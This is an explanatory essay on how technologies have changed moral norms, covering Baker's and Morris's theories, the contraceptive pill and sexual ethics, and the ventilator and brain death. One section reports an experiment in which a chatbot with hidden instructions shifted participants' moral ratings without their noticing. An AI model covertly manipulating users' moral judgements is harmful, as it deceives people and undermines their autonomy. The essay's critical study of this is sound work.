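# Historical cases of technology changing morality, and how far they apply to AI

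## Robert Baker's and Ian Morris's theories of moral change

Technomoral change is change in a society's moral beliefs, norms or practices to which a technology contributes. Scholars study it mainly through past cases. Often-discussed cases include the contraceptive pill and attitudes to sex outside marriage, the mechanical ventilator and the definition of death, and the plough and beliefs about women's work. "Moral" is used descriptively here. In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) write about what people believe to be good or obligatory and how they act on those beliefs. They leave open whether the beliefs are correct and whether moral truth ever changes.

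Writers on AI turn to these cases because there is a record of how older technologies affected a society's values over several generations, and AI is too new to have one. Part of the field was also meant for forecasting. According to *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022), the philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra and two colleagues developed an account of technomoral change in 2009 to help people write plausible scenarios for technologies not yet in use. But anyone arguing from the plough or the pill to AI needs some reason to think that they affect morality in similar ways, and it helps to know what those ways are.

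### Six mechanisms

Danaher and Sætra list six. The first two concern decisions, the next three relationships, and the last perception.

1. Technology adds options, and sometimes removes them. The ventilator made it possible to keep a body going after the brain had stopped working, which raised new questions about organ donation and led to the concept of brain death, an example Baker uses too.
2. It changes the costs of a decision. Contraception lowered the risk that sex would lead to pregnancy. Anonymous online comment lowered the risk of being rude to someone.
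3. It makes new relationships possible, with people far away and, more controversially, with robots and AI systems.
4. It changes the burdens within relationships. Once everyone carries a phone, an employer may expect an answer in the evening, and some countries have passed laws against that expectation.
5. It shifts the balance of power. The sociologist Stephen Barley found that American car salespeople became more honest once customers could compare prices online and simply hang up the phone.
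6. It changes moral perception. Ultrasound, on the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek's analysis, shows expectant parents a separate being and a possible patient.

One device can work in all six ways at once, as Danaher and Sætra illustrate with the smartphone. But knowing the mechanism is not enough to predict which way morals will move. Some researchers credit washing machines and ready meals with freeing women for careers outside the home, while others argue that the machines raised expectations of cleanliness and kept women at home doing housework. Danaher and Sætra do not choose between these accounts or rank the mechanisms. Nor do they assume that technology is decisive, since ideologies, institutions and material constraints also matter. Their list is a guide to where to look for technology's effects on morality. Robert Baker and Ian Morris are more ambitious. Each has a general theory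 of what drives moral change, and the two theories have very little in common.

### Baker's moral revolutions

Baker, a philosopher and historian of medical ethics, published *The Structure of Moral Revolutions* in 2019. The title echoes Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), and Baker intends the parallel literally. Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science" inside a paradigm, a general way of seeing their subject. Eventually they meet anomalies, results that the paradigm cannot accommodate. Someone proposes a rival paradigm, most colleagues resist it, and if enough of them eventually adopt it, the science has had a revolution. Words also change their meaning. "Planet" meant a wandering star to astronomers who put the Earth at the centre, but after Copernicus it came to mean a body that, like the Earth, goes round the Sun.

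Baker defines a morality as the framework of shared standards that members of a community absorb and use to praise and blame one another. Like a scientific paradigm, a morality can run into anomalies, which are people or conduct that the prevailing standards handle badly. Dissidents then play the role that Kuhn gave to rebellious scientists. McCullough, in a review of *The Structure of Moral Revolutions*, divides the process into five steps: dissidents criticise the anomaly and develop new ideas; they spread those ideas; the ideas enter rules and laws; society at large accepts them; and people stop talking in the old terms. Baker complains that bioethics textbooks usually stop after the first step.

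Baker sorts moral change by whether anyone intended it and whether the underlying framework changed. In a moral revolution, people deliberately replace one shared moral framework with another. A moral reform is also deliberate but leaves the framework in place. Moral drift is change that no reformers intended.

Baker illustrates the difference between moral reform and moral drift with the history of illegitimacy, which Danaher retells in *Moral Revolution, Moral Reform and Moral Drift* (2020), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions. The First World War killed many British men before they could marry the mothers of their children, and unmarried mothers became more common. A national council campaigned for these families and won laws that gave state support to all children, punished fathers who did not pay, kept the mothers out of the workhouse and made a child legitimate if the parents later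 married. Baker counts this as reform because the campaigners presented the children as innocent victims and did not challenge the ideal of female chastity. The United States had no such campaign. Divorce became easier, contraception spread, some children of unmarried mothers became famous (Marilyn Monroe was one), and legitimacy gradually stopped mattering, which Baker counts as drift. His opening example of a revolution is gay rights, where organisations such as Stonewall set out to replace a view of homosexuality as deviance with one based on individual freedom.

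Oddly, the American drift went deeper than the British reform, at least at first, because in America the ideal of chastity itself declined. Baker's readers disagree about whether his theory allows drift to go this deep. Nickel and colleagues describe both reform and drift as change without a new paradigm, while McCullough and Danaher read Baker as saying that drift can shift a paradigm. Baker calls drift "transformational moral change" (quoted in Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues' 2022 *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions*), which favours the second reading. The disagreement matters for technology because, if a device changes morals without anyone campaigning for the change, the result is drift by definition. On the first reading, technology could therefore never change morals deeply without campaigners.

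Danaher doubts Baker's categories. Baker never defines a moral paradigm in general terms, so people can disagree about whether a change is a revolution or a reform. Many gay activists, for example, argued that they were born gay. This argument accepts the old premise that what is natural is good and disputes only how it applies, so it is unclear whether they were revolutionaries or reformers. Similarly, Baker treats the American campaign against duels as a reform, while the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah treats the end of duelling in Britain as a moral revolution. Danaher also objects to the word "drift", which in biology means change by chance. Some unplanned moral change looks more like adaptation to new conditions, and Baker's scheme has no separate category for it.

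Nickel and colleagues object instead that Baker plays down technology. They take an example from his own book, in which women in nineteenth-century Britain demanded access to public toilets, against Victorian ideas of what was proper for a woman. Baker focuses on the women's advocacy groups, which Nickel and colleagues say pushes the invention and spread of the flushing toilet into the background, along with wider social and economic change. They add that Baker has left out one of the better parts of Kuhn's theory. Kuhn's scientists go through a period of insecurity when they can no longer solve their puzzles, whereas Baker's moral revolutions are struggles between opposed interests. Nickel and colleagues think confusion drives much of moral change, because a new technology leaves people unsure which of their values apply and they have to improvise.

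Baker does discuss both technology and moral uncertainty. According to Klenk and colleagues, Baker argues that stethoscopes and microscopes helped to turn Americans against abortion in the nineteenth century. In *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022) credit Baker with the phrase "morally disruptive technology" and trace a link between such disruption and moral uncertainty to Baker's earlier book from 2013. Baker's definition of a moral revolution is a harder problem. Klenk and colleagues compare it to the definition of murder, which requires an intention to kill. On Baker's view, a change is a revolution only if dissidents meant to bring it about. Technology can help or provoke them, but it cannot make a revolution without them. This does not seem absurd in the toilets case, because the flushing toilet made the demand practical but did not by itself remove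 the norm that kept women from using one in public.

Criticism of the analogy with Kuhn goes back to the 1970s. Kathryn Parsons proposed a Kuhnian account of moral revolutions in 1974, and in 1978 Palmer and Schagrin objected that morality has no real counterpart to paradigms, anomalies and crises. Klenk and colleagues observe that Baker mentions this criticism without answering it. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants did answer it in 2018, arguing that ordinary people's everyday moral practice is shared widely enough to play the role of normal science. *Understanding Robert Baker*, an undated conference abstract, identifies two further gaps: Baker offers no measure of moral progress, and he says little about what happens inside the individuals who become dissidents, even though his theory relies heavily on them.

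### Morris's three stages

Morris, an archaeologist and historian, begins *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) with an encounter in a Greek village in 1982. An old man, Mr. George, was riding a donkey while his wife walked beside it under a heavy sack. When a student asked why she was not riding, he said that she did not have a donkey. Morris explains both his answer and the students' surprise at it in terms of energy capture, which is all the energy a society takes from its environment, including food, fuel and raw materials.

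According to a reader's summary of the book on Goodreads, the amount of energy per person in Western economies rose about sixfold, from 38,000 kilocalories a day in 1800 to 230,000 in the 1970s. (A person eats somewhat more than 2,000.) Morris divides the last twenty thousand years into three stages by source of energy, and matches each stage with a set of values.

| Stage | Source of energy | Attitude to hierarchy | Attitude to violence |
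|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers | Wild plants and animals | Prefer equality to most kinds of hierarchy | Quite tolerant |
| Farmers | Domesticated plants and animals | Prefer hierarchy to equality | Less tolerant |
| Fossil-fuel users | Coal, gas and oil as well as living plants and animals | Prefer equality of most kinds | Very intolerant |

Hierarchy here covers politics, wealth and gender. In most farming societies, people thought that commoners should obey monarchs and wives their husbands, and they saw nothing wrong with slavery or great differences in wealth. Foragers were more likely to put a man who acted superior back in his place. Today most people favour democracy and equality between the sexes and dislike large inequalities of wealth. Tolerance of violence and tolerance of hierarchy change differently, as Ranalli (2016) points out in *Fueling Value Change*. Tolerance of violence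 falls at each stage as energy per person rises, while tolerance of hierarchy rises with farming and then falls again, by different amounts in each area.

Morris argues that the way a society captures energy shapes its values through its social organisation, an idea he sums up as "each age gets the thought it needs". Each way of capturing energy involves tasks that some kinds of society perform better than others. Farming needs a large workforce and an elaborate division of labour, which are easier to maintain in a community that accepts rank and discourages people from settling quarrels by force. A farming community can hold other values, but Morris expects it to do worse in competition with its neighbours, so that over the centuries nearly all farming societies end up with much the same outlook. In a tiny foraging band, by contrast, people do better if they value equality and are willing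 to fight when necessary.

Morris's book also describes values as traits that people adjust for themselves, which is a much faster process than selection between groups. His story about fieldwork in Kenya is an example of this faster process. Pitetti (2017) recounts it in a review, *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*. Morris and a companion arrived determined not to behave like colonial anthropologists with underpaid servants, but they found that they could not look after themselves and hired local women to cook and fetch water. Morris takes this as evidence that a farming society imposes farming values. Pitetti replies that Kenya and England belong to the same fossil-fuel economy, in which people in poorer countries work for people in richer ones, and that the trip merely made this arrangement visible. On either interpretation, no society competed with another, so the story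 is not evidence for selection between groups.

Among the four respondents with chapters in the book, the classicist Richard Seaford insists that classical Athens, a farming society that does not fit the farming type, challenges the model rather than merely qualifying it. The historian Jonathan Spence finds the picture bland and says it gives no sense of what life in these societies was like. Morris answers both by accepting the charge of reductionism. He argues that all scholarship simplifies, and that the only question is how much simplification a given problem needs. His three stages are "ideal types" that trade accuracy for clarity, and he claims that the framework fits about 95 per cent of everyone who has ever lived.

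This reply has some force against Spence but less against Seaford. A theory about what competition makes likely can allow for one exception like Athens, but Morris should say how many it can allow for, and a general defence of simplification doesn't do that. Morris does offer one test, which is whether values other than those about hierarchy and violence follow the same pattern. Danaher, though sympathetic, has doubts about the evidence, and in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) calls the book perhaps Morris's "flakiest" in its data.

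Seaford also objects on political grounds that Morris makes the ideas of modern capitalism look like laws of nature by assuming that competition and efficiency drive all cultural evolution. Morris dismisses this by comparing critics of ideology to Dorothy in Oz, looking for a wizard behind the curtain, and says that societies run on common sense, the ability to learn from experience. Pitetti is unconvinced, and notes that Morris later equates common sense with embracing markets and wage labour. Morris seems to concede Seaford's point by doing so.

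In *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self*, Korsgaard (2015) offers a philosophical critique of Morris's theory of values. Philosophers have good reason to respond to Morris, because he concludes that those who look for a single best system of values are probably wasting their time. The history alone cannot establish that. Even if Morris is right about why farmers accepted hierarchy, they may still have been wrong to accept it, a question Danaher and Sætra set aside by limiting themselves to what people believe. To reach his stronger conclusion, Morris also needs the premise that a value is nothing more than its usefulness to the group that holds it.

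Morris expects fossil-fuel values to stop being useful fairly soon, and a fourth set to replace them as energy capture changes again. Morris discusses AI mostly when speculating about the future. An earlier book, *Why the West Rules—For Now* (2010), ends by contrasting the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast of a "Singularity", in which human and machine intelligence merge, with the possibility of a general collapse. But the three-stage theory has no obvious place for AI, because AI uses energy rather than capturing it. Anyone applying the theory to AI has to add something to it, as Danaher has since tried to do.

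### What drives change

Baker and Morris's basic disagreement is over what would have happened without the campaigners. Baker includes campaigners in his definition of a moral revolution. Morris's theory implies that campaigners succeed when their values suit the way their society gets its energy, and that if one group of reformers had failed, another would have come along. Baker would count most of the change that Morris describes as drift. It fits better in the category of "evolutionary" moral change, which Danaher has proposed and Klenk and colleagues discuss. Nobody intends this kind of change, but pressures in the environment still push it in a particular direction.

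The stigma of illegitimacy offers a small test of the two theories, because it faded in both Britain and the United States, though only Britain had a campaign against it. That seems to fit Morris's theory better than Baker's, since both countries were fossil-fuel societies. But energy does not explain why the stigma faded when it did, after more than a century of coal, or why British law changed while the chastity ideal was still intact. Explaining these requires the war, the council and its tactics. Some of the apparent conflict between the theories is a difference of scale, since Morris's covers thousands of years and Baker's covers decades or generations.

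Neither theory covers all the standard cases. The plough fits Morris's theory because it is a technology of energy capture, but Hopster and colleagues point out that no dissidents drove the changes that followed it, so Baker would not call them a revolution. The pill and the ventilator capture no energy, so Morris could treat them only as products of a fossil-fuel society. That would leave each device's particular effects unexplained.

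### How scholars choose the cases

Hopster and colleagues say they wanted variety in their four cases. They chose duelling pistols because Appiah had already described the end of duelling as a moral revolution but had overlooked the weapons, and the pill because writers on moral change so often discuss it. Meat substitutes gave them a change still under way, and the plough gave them a very old one. They reject the idea that technology determines morals. But they started from large moral changes, then looked for technology's part in them, and selected cases where technology seemed, at first sight, to have played a noteworthy part.

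That procedure is sensible for finding out how technology changes morals, but it cannot show how often this happens, because it excludes any device that left morals as they were. Other authors use largely the same cases. Nickel and colleagues chose the home pregnancy test, the pill and brain death partly because source material was available and partly because earlier writers had discussed them. Klenk and colleagues suspect a further bias in work on moral revolutions, where most of the examples are changes that the authors seem to approve of. To estimate how often a new technology changes a society's morals, researchers would have to list technologies without regard to their effects and count those that changed morals little or not at all.

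## The contraceptive pill and sexual ethics

In 1960 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first contraceptive pill. On the usual account, the pill made sex outside marriage less risky by making pregnancy less likely, so more unmarried people had sex and norms of chastity weakened. The pill did reduce the risk of pregnancy. Goldin and Katz (2002), in *The Power of the Pill*, put that risk over a year of typical use at 3 per cent for the pill, against 12 per cent for the condom and 20 per cent for the diaphragm. It is harder to establish that the lower risk led more unmarried people to have sex, or that this weakened norms of chastity.

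In surveys that Hopster and colleagues cite, the share of Americans who thought premarital sex "not wrong at all" rose from 29 per cent in the early 1970s to 55 per cent by the 2010s. This rise does not closely match the spread of the pill. The surveys start about a decade after the FDA approved the pill, so they miss the 1960s, and most of the period they cover came after the pill had become common among young single women. By 1976, 73 per cent of single 18- and 19-year-old women who had ever used contraception had taken it. If the pill caused the later rise in tolerance, it must have worked slowly, perhaps through the generation that grew up with it.

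### Campaigners, a war and the age of majority

The pill exists partly because campaigners wanted to change sexual morality. Margaret Sanger opened the first American birth control clinic in 1916, in violation of state law. In 1950 she persuaded an heiress, Katherine McCormick, to fund research on an oral contraceptive, and three years later McCormick promised to pay for the researcher Gregory Pincus's project until it was complete. According to Hopster and colleagues, the activists behind contraceptive research wanted women to be free to enjoy sex without risking pregnancy, and also hoped for fewer abortions and new ideas about sexuality and gender roles. This part of the history fits Baker's account, in which moral revolutions need dissidents.

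But the pill's approval did little at first for single women, whose conduct the chastity norm mainly governed. By 1965, 41 per cent of married women under 30 who used contraception were on the pill. Until the late 1960s, however, no state let a doctor prescribe it to an unmarried minor without her parents' consent, and in most states people were minors until 21. Some women got a prescription by pretending to be engaged. Even researchers were reluctant to address the subject, and a major national fertility survey in 1970 left out unmarried women.

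Access widened when states lowered the age of majority and allowed "mature minors" to consent to their own treatment. Goldin and Katz argue that these changes came from a growing sense, due in part to the Vietnam War, that young people had earned greater rights, and had little to do with demand for contraception. In Baker's terms this is closer to drift, since the legislators who gave single women access to the pill mostly had other aims.

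### Marriage, births and careers

States changed their laws in different years, which gave economists a natural experiment. Goldin and Katz studied American women graduates born between 1935 and 1957 to see whether early marriage fell faster among those who turned 18 in states that had already given minors access to contraception. This method, difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences between states and changes that affected the whole country. Access reduced the share of graduates who married before 23 by about 2 percentage points, or about 3 points where women had access by 17. The total fall between women born in the 1940s and those born in the early 1950s was 8.7 points, so the pill would account for between a quarter and just over a third of it.

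Goldin and Katz also connected the pill to women's careers. Women made up 10 per cent of first-year law students in 1970 and 36 per cent in 1980. Long professional training was less risky for a woman who was confident she would not become pregnant. As more people married late, a woman who waited also still had plenty of potential husbands.

Martha Bailey made a similar comparison for births in 2006, and estimated that access to the pill before 21 made women 7 percentage points less likely to have a child before 22. Bailey later found errors in the data and cut the estimate to one or two points at most, as Myers (2012) recounts in *Power of the pill or power of abortion?*

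Myers's own results cast even more doubt on the pill's influence. Four earlier studies, including Bailey's and Goldin and Katz's, disagreed about when young women gained access to the pill in 35 of 51 jurisdictions (the states and the District of Columbia). Abortion also often became available to young women in the same places at about the same time. Goldin and Katz had controlled for whether abortion was legal, but not for whether minors could consent to it. When Myers repeated their main comparison on their own data with corrected dates, the 2-point effect on marriage disappeared. Abortion had much larger effects. The table gives Myers's estimates for women in general, in percentage points, compared with states where abortion was illegal. A "shotgun" marriage here is one followed by a birth within eight months.

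| Event before age 19 | Abortion legal, minors could not consent | Abortion legal, minors could consent |
|---|---|---|
| First birth | 2.8 lower | 5.0 lower |
| First marriage | 4.1 lower | 5.5 lower |
| Shotgun marriage | 3.2 lower | 5.6 lower |

The published version, *The Power of Abortion Policy* (Myers 2017), reaches the same conclusion. Its main estimates are that where young women could readily get a legal abortion, first births before 19 fell by 34 per cent, first marriages by 19 per cent and shotgun marriages by 63 per cent (quoted in a post of the same title on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, 2017).

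An increase in sex among young women could explain why such a reliable contraceptive had so little effect on births, as Myers illustrates with a rough calculation. Among sexually active young women, the chance of pregnancy in the first year might have fallen from 63 per cent for those born in 1945 to 49 per cent for those born in 1955. But the share of women who had sex before 18 rose from 31 to 47 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a pregnancy rate among all young women of 20 per cent in the older group and 23 per cent in the younger one, so on these assumptions the increase in sex more than offset the better protection.

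Myers is more convincing on marriage and births, although the pill may have had some effect. Many women travelled to another state for an abortion, which blurs comparisons between states. When Myers included only states that had legalised abortion early and states more than 500 miles from the main places offering it, access to the pill reduced births before age 19 by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 6.4 for access to abortion. Myers did not re-examine the pill's effect on careers. Contraception could affect careers without changing the number of births, because a girl who expects to control when she has children may make more ambitious plans, as the Institute for Women's Policy Research (IWPR) notes in *The Economic Effects of Contraceptive Access*.

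The main problem for sexual ethics is that these economists measured marriages, births and jobs, not people's views of right and wrong. The outcome closest to morality is sexual behaviour, and Myers accepts that the pill probably fuelled the sexual revolution. But the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about marriage. Teenage sex became more common among women born in the early 1950s, just as access to the pill was widening, but the public survey data did not record each woman's state, so Myers could not compare states that widened access early with those that did so later.

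Comparing states might miss a change in morals that spread from one state to another. If young people in Ohio changed their minds about sex because of what they heard about life in California, opinion would have moved in both states together. The method would then count the change as part of the national trend.

### Shame

Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner (2014), in *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years*, do try to explain attitudes. In their economic model, a young woman weighs the pleasure of sex against the risk of a birth outside marriage, which would reduce her earnings and her chances of a good match, and would also make her ashamed. Her shame depends on her parents, who try to instil it to protect her, and on her friends, because she feels less of it if they are having sex too. Better contraception lowers the risk of such a birth, so parents put less effort into instilling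 shame. More girls then have sex, which reduces the shame for the others. The model also covers churches and governments, which gave charity to unmarried mothers and so had their own reason to stigmatise premarital sex.

American attitudes to premarital sex lagged behind behaviour. In 1968 about 40 per cent of 19-year-old women had had premarital sex, but only 15 per cent of women thought it was not wrong or only sometimes wrong. By 1983 the figures were 73 and 45 per cent. This roughly fits the idea that people first responded to the lower risk of pregnancy and then revised their morals. The evidence is not conclusive, because it compares the behaviour of 19-year-olds with the attitudes of women of all ages, so some of the gap may be between generations.

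Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also looked at a survey that followed American teenagers in the mid-1990s. Among girls who had not yet had sex at the first interview, those with more sexually experienced schoolmates were more likely to have had sex by the second. Shame still influenced girls' behaviour, even though contraception was easy to get.

The model can reproduce the historical rise in premarital sex and the rise in births outside marriage that accompanied better contraception. This shows that the explanation is possible, but other causes could have produced the same trends. The explanation also concerns contraception in general, including the spread of knowledge about it, rather than the pill in particular. The share of American women who had had premarital sex by age 19 rose from 6 per cent in 1900 to about 40 per cent in 1968. Most of that increase must have happened without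 the pill, because few single women could get it until the end of that period.

### Rival causes

Young people's sexual norms also changed radically in the 1920s, when writers began to use the phrase "sexual revolution". Hopster and colleagues note that some scholars credit contraception for that change too, but the pill did not yet exist. The other usual explanations for changing sexual norms are individualism and women's growing employment, and their effects are difficult to separate from the pill's. If Goldin and Katz are right about careers, for example, the pill caused some of the growth in women's professional work. Goldin and Katz find the revival of feminism the hardest alternative to assess, because it encouraged women to aim for the same careers that the pill made easier to pursue.

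The lower risk of pregnancy also does not explain everything that changed. Acceptance of homosexuality grew too, although same-sex couples had never risked pregnancy. Hopster and colleagues suggest that contraception weakened the argument that sex is legitimate only if it could produce children. Once most married couples were using contraception, that argument counted against them too. This explanation depends on people noticing that their own conduct no longer fits a principle they hold, rather than on sex becoming less risky.

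Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, takes three requirements for a good explanation from the sociologist Raymond Boudon, and the claim that the pill changed sexual morality meets none of them. An explanation should address a particular change in a particular place rather than value change in general. It should explain the change through what individuals did, because technologies and institutions can influence people but cannot act. It should also make sense of their actions as a response to their situation as they saw it.

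Van de Poel sketches a better explanation for the Netherlands, where the pill arrived in the early 1960s. Dutch family doctors had been reluctant to prescribe contraceptives because the existing ones were unreliable and the doctors did not want to add to the number of abortions. A reliable pill removed that objection. The pill was also less embarrassing than a condom, since a woman did not take it at the time of sex and might want it for medical reasons. By 1976, 40 per cent of Dutch women were using it, and van de Poel doubts that all of them wanted looser morals.

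Private values had also begun to shift before the pill arrived, although the public norm had not. A norm can last a long time after many people privately reject it if they believe that everyone else accepts it. On this account, the pill made it easier for people to act on views that many of them already held, and its wide use for respectable reasons made it ordinary. Condoms had reduced the risk of pregnancy for centuries without having this effect, so lower risk is at most part of the explanation. Van de Poel's sketch seems the most plausible account of the pill's role, but neither it nor any of the economists' estimates can be used to calculate how much of the rise from 29 to 55 per cent the pill caused.

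### From the pill to chatbots

The pill changed people's options and the consequences of choosing them. AI systems can do this too, but a chatbot can also discuss right and wrong with its users. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment on whether such discussions change people's judgements.

Fifty-three young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler. For each scenario, they rated how immoral the conduct was from 1 to 9 and how much punishment it deserved, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the scenario again. For four scenarios the chatbot discussed the case, with hidden instructions to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below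 5. For the other four it made small talk, for instance about cats and dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all the scenarios again.

Ratings that started low rose on average from 3.2 to 4.4 after the conversation, and to 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings that started high fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings in the small-talk condition hardly changed. Measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d, for which 0.8 is conventionally large), the immediate effects were between 0.74 and 1.58. The largest effect at two weeks is 2.07 in the paper's abstract but 2.27 in its results section. Teng and colleagues say that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the change between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant. The result for stricter judgements also comes from only 26 people, because many participants gave no low ratings initially.

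The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, which is a weakness in the design because extreme ratings tend to become less extreme when people rate the same thing again. Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the small-talk scenarios into high and low starting ratings. They found no drift towards the middle straight after the conversations, so the immediate effect looks sound. Over the next two weeks, however, high ratings in the small-talk condition fell too, which makes the lasting shift towards leniency less certain. The comparison with small talk also doesn't show whether five minutes of thinking about the scenario with a neutral partner would have had the same effect.

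The term "moral values" overstates what changed. The researchers chose scenarios that people in a pilot study had rated as moderately wrong, without much confidence in their ratings. Views on punishment changed little and inconsistently. Participants found both versions of the chatbot about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants did not notice the persuasion, but the evidence is indirect.

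Even so, if the immediate effect is real, the direction of any moral change would depend heavily on who writes the chatbot's instructions, since these determined which judgements became stricter and which more lenient. The pill, by contrast, made one kind of conduct less risky for anyone who took it. Sanger and McCormick also had moral aims, but a woman could take the pill without listening to their opinions, and she knew what it was for. The participants in Hong Kong did not know that the chatbot was meant to change their ratings.

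The pill's history is more useful for understanding how private opinions become a norm. In both the shame model and the Dutch case, people responded to what others did or seemed to believe. Chatbots that nudged everyone towards the middle would make people's judgements more alike without necessarily making a society stricter or more permissive. To weaken a norm as thoroughly as the chastity norm weakened, chatbots would probably have to push many people the same way for years, and those people would have to notice that others had moved too. An experiment with 53 people who never met cannot test this, but a study of a whole population could. Researchers would have to separate the effect of chatbots from everything else that was changing at the same time, as Myers had to separate the effect of the pill from that of abortion, and ask people directly about their moral beliefs.

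## The mechanical ventilator and the definition of death

Until the 1950s, doctors seldom had to decide whether death meant the failure of the brain or of the heart and lungs, because one soon followed the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death*, severe brain damage stopped a patient's breathing and then the heart, and if the heart and lungs failed first, the lack of oxygen eventually destroyed the brain. The mechanical ventilator changed this by pumping air into the lungs of patients who could not breathe on their own. Breathing needs signals from the brainstem, but the heart has its own rhythm and can keep beating as long as it gets oxygen. Some patients on ventilators therefore had a pulse and warm skin but no detectable brain activity.

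Philosophers of technology call this conceptual disruption, when a technology creates situations that people cannot classify with their existing concepts, here "alive" and "dead". Doctors eventually responded with the concept of brain death. They now count people as dead once all brain function has irreversibly stopped, even while a machine keeps breathing and circulation going.

### From the ventilator to the statute

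Doctors took more than a decade to arrive at a new definition of death. In 1955 the neurologist C. Miller Fisher described comatose patients for whom "we had no language", as Nickel and colleagues recount. Two years later, anaesthesiologists asked Pope Pius XII how to treat such patients. The pope replied that defining death was a job for doctors, and especially for anaesthesiologists. One American newspaper took this to mean that doctors had the right to do everything possible to keep a patient alive, while another took it to mean that they could withdraw artificial means of reviving a patient.

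Organ transplantation made it more important to decide when a person was dead. Surgeons performed the first successful kidney transplant in 1954 and the first heart transplant in 1967. Organs deteriorate quickly without oxygen, so a body with a beating heart was the best source, provided the donor was dead. Participants at a 1966 Ciba Foundation symposium could not agree on whether to redefine death or what its signs should be. Some warned against redefining it only to make transplants easier.

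In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, chaired by Henry Beecher, published criteria for what it called "irreversible coma". Its members had debated whether to offer criteria for coma, criteria for brain death or a new definition of death itself. Most doctors soon accepted the criteria, but the law varied from state to state. For a time, according to The New Atlantis' *What and When Is Death?*, a patient whom doctors could pronounce dead in Kansas would still have been legally alive in neighbouring Missouri. In 1981 a presidential commission proposed the Uniform Determination of Death Act, under which a person is dead if either circulation and breathing, or all functions of the entire brain, including the brainstem, have irreversibly ceased. By the early 1980s every state recognised the brain standard through legislation or court decisions.

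### Moral uncertainty and inquiry

Nickel and colleagues use this history to explain why some technologies unsettle morality more than others. A new technology can cause confusion about values, which they call moral uncertainty. This uncertainty is distressing, so people begin a shared search for concepts and values that would resolve it, which Nickel and colleagues call moral inquiry. Participants in an inquiry must still be able to reach agreement, so controversy alone does not count. A new technology can change people's habits without causing moral uncertainty or inquiry if everyone sees at once how to adjust.

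Factual and moral uncertainty were hard to separate in the ventilator case. Doctors did not know what a flat EEG (a recording showing no electrical activity in the brain) meant, whether to keep ventilating a patient whose coma seemed irreversible, or whether surgeons could take that patient's organs. All of these questions involved the word "dead", which both describes a body and implies how people should treat it. Nickel and colleagues found no references to moral theories in this debate, although philosophers often define moral uncertainty as not knowing which moral theory is correct. The participants were trying to work out what kind of case they faced.

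Fisher's remark, the appeal to the pope and the conflicting newspaper reports are good evidence that people were confused well before 1968, but weaker evidence that this confusion led to the new definition, because surgeons' need for organs could also have led to it.

Lane (2025), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following*, objects that disagreement and personal discomfort cannot be what makes a technology disruptive, because both are normal in healthy moral inquiry. Science, too, benefits when rivals stubbornly defend their theories. Lane proposes that a technology is socially disruptive when it undermines "deep agreement", the shared ways of judging that people need before they can argue productively.

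The ventilator is Lane's main example, but its early history fits Nickel and colleagues' account better. The pope and the doctors agreed that medicine should define death, and the Harvard committee produced a definition that most other doctors accepted. Some later disputes seem to lack that underlying agreement, because families reject the doctors' judgement altogether.

### What the new concept changed

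The philosopher Jozef Keulartz and co-authors, quoted by Nickel and colleagues, point out that surgeons still had to wait until a donor was dead, but that the dead now included patients whom doctors would previously have considered alive. In 2007 American surgeons took more than 28,000 organs from about 8,000 dead donors, and doctors had pronounced roughly 90 per cent of those donors dead by the brain standard. Baker treats the case as a moral revolution, but society kept its norm and changed what it allowed by reclassifying some of the people it protected, whereas in the usual story of the pill the norm of chastity itself weakened.

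In *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025) instead count the "dead donor rule", under which removing organs must not cause the donor's death, among the new norms that came with brain death. The two descriptions are compatible if doctors already accepted the prohibition and only later needed to state it as a formal rule.

Danaher and Sætra list the ventilator as a technology that gave people new options. Hopster and colleagues reply that this leaves out a step, which they call conceptual mediation. They argue that people needed a concept for a ventilated body without a working brain before they could say whether doctors might disconnect it or surgeons might take its organs. In their scheme, a technology first alters people's options, relationships or perceptions, and people then use concepts to work out which rights and duties follow. This is their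 main argument, which applies to concepts in general and develops an idea from earlier work by Hopster and Guido Löhr.

The weak version of this claim is that concepts often play this part in moral change. The moderate version is that they always do, and the strong version adds that moral change always requires a new or altered concept. Hopster and colleagues find the moderate version plausible, but their argument needs only the weak one, and a single case could support no more than that.

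Two rejected alternatives to brain death make the weak version convincing. Soon after the Harvard report, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that nobody knew exactly where life ended, so doctors should treat patients in this condition as possibly alive. He thought doctors could still turn off the ventilator, because they had no duty to prolong such a life artificially, but surgeons could not remove organs first. Other philosophers hold that a person dies when consciousness is permanently lost, even if the body lives on. The bioethicist Robert Veatch would let surgeons take organs from patients in a vegetative state, most of whom can breathe unaided, if the patients had wanted this or their families did. With the same machines, Jonas's view would have ruled out donors with beating hearts, and Veatch's would have allowed many more of them.

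### The need for organs

Critics have long accused the Harvard committee of redefining death to obtain organs. The committee gave them grounds by citing the need to prevent controversy over obtaining organs as one of its main reasons for the change, as The New Atlantis notes. Nickel and colleagues accept that some members wanted criteria that would not hold back transplantation, but their statement that the committee carefully avoided suggesting such a motive is hard to reconcile with the reason it gave.

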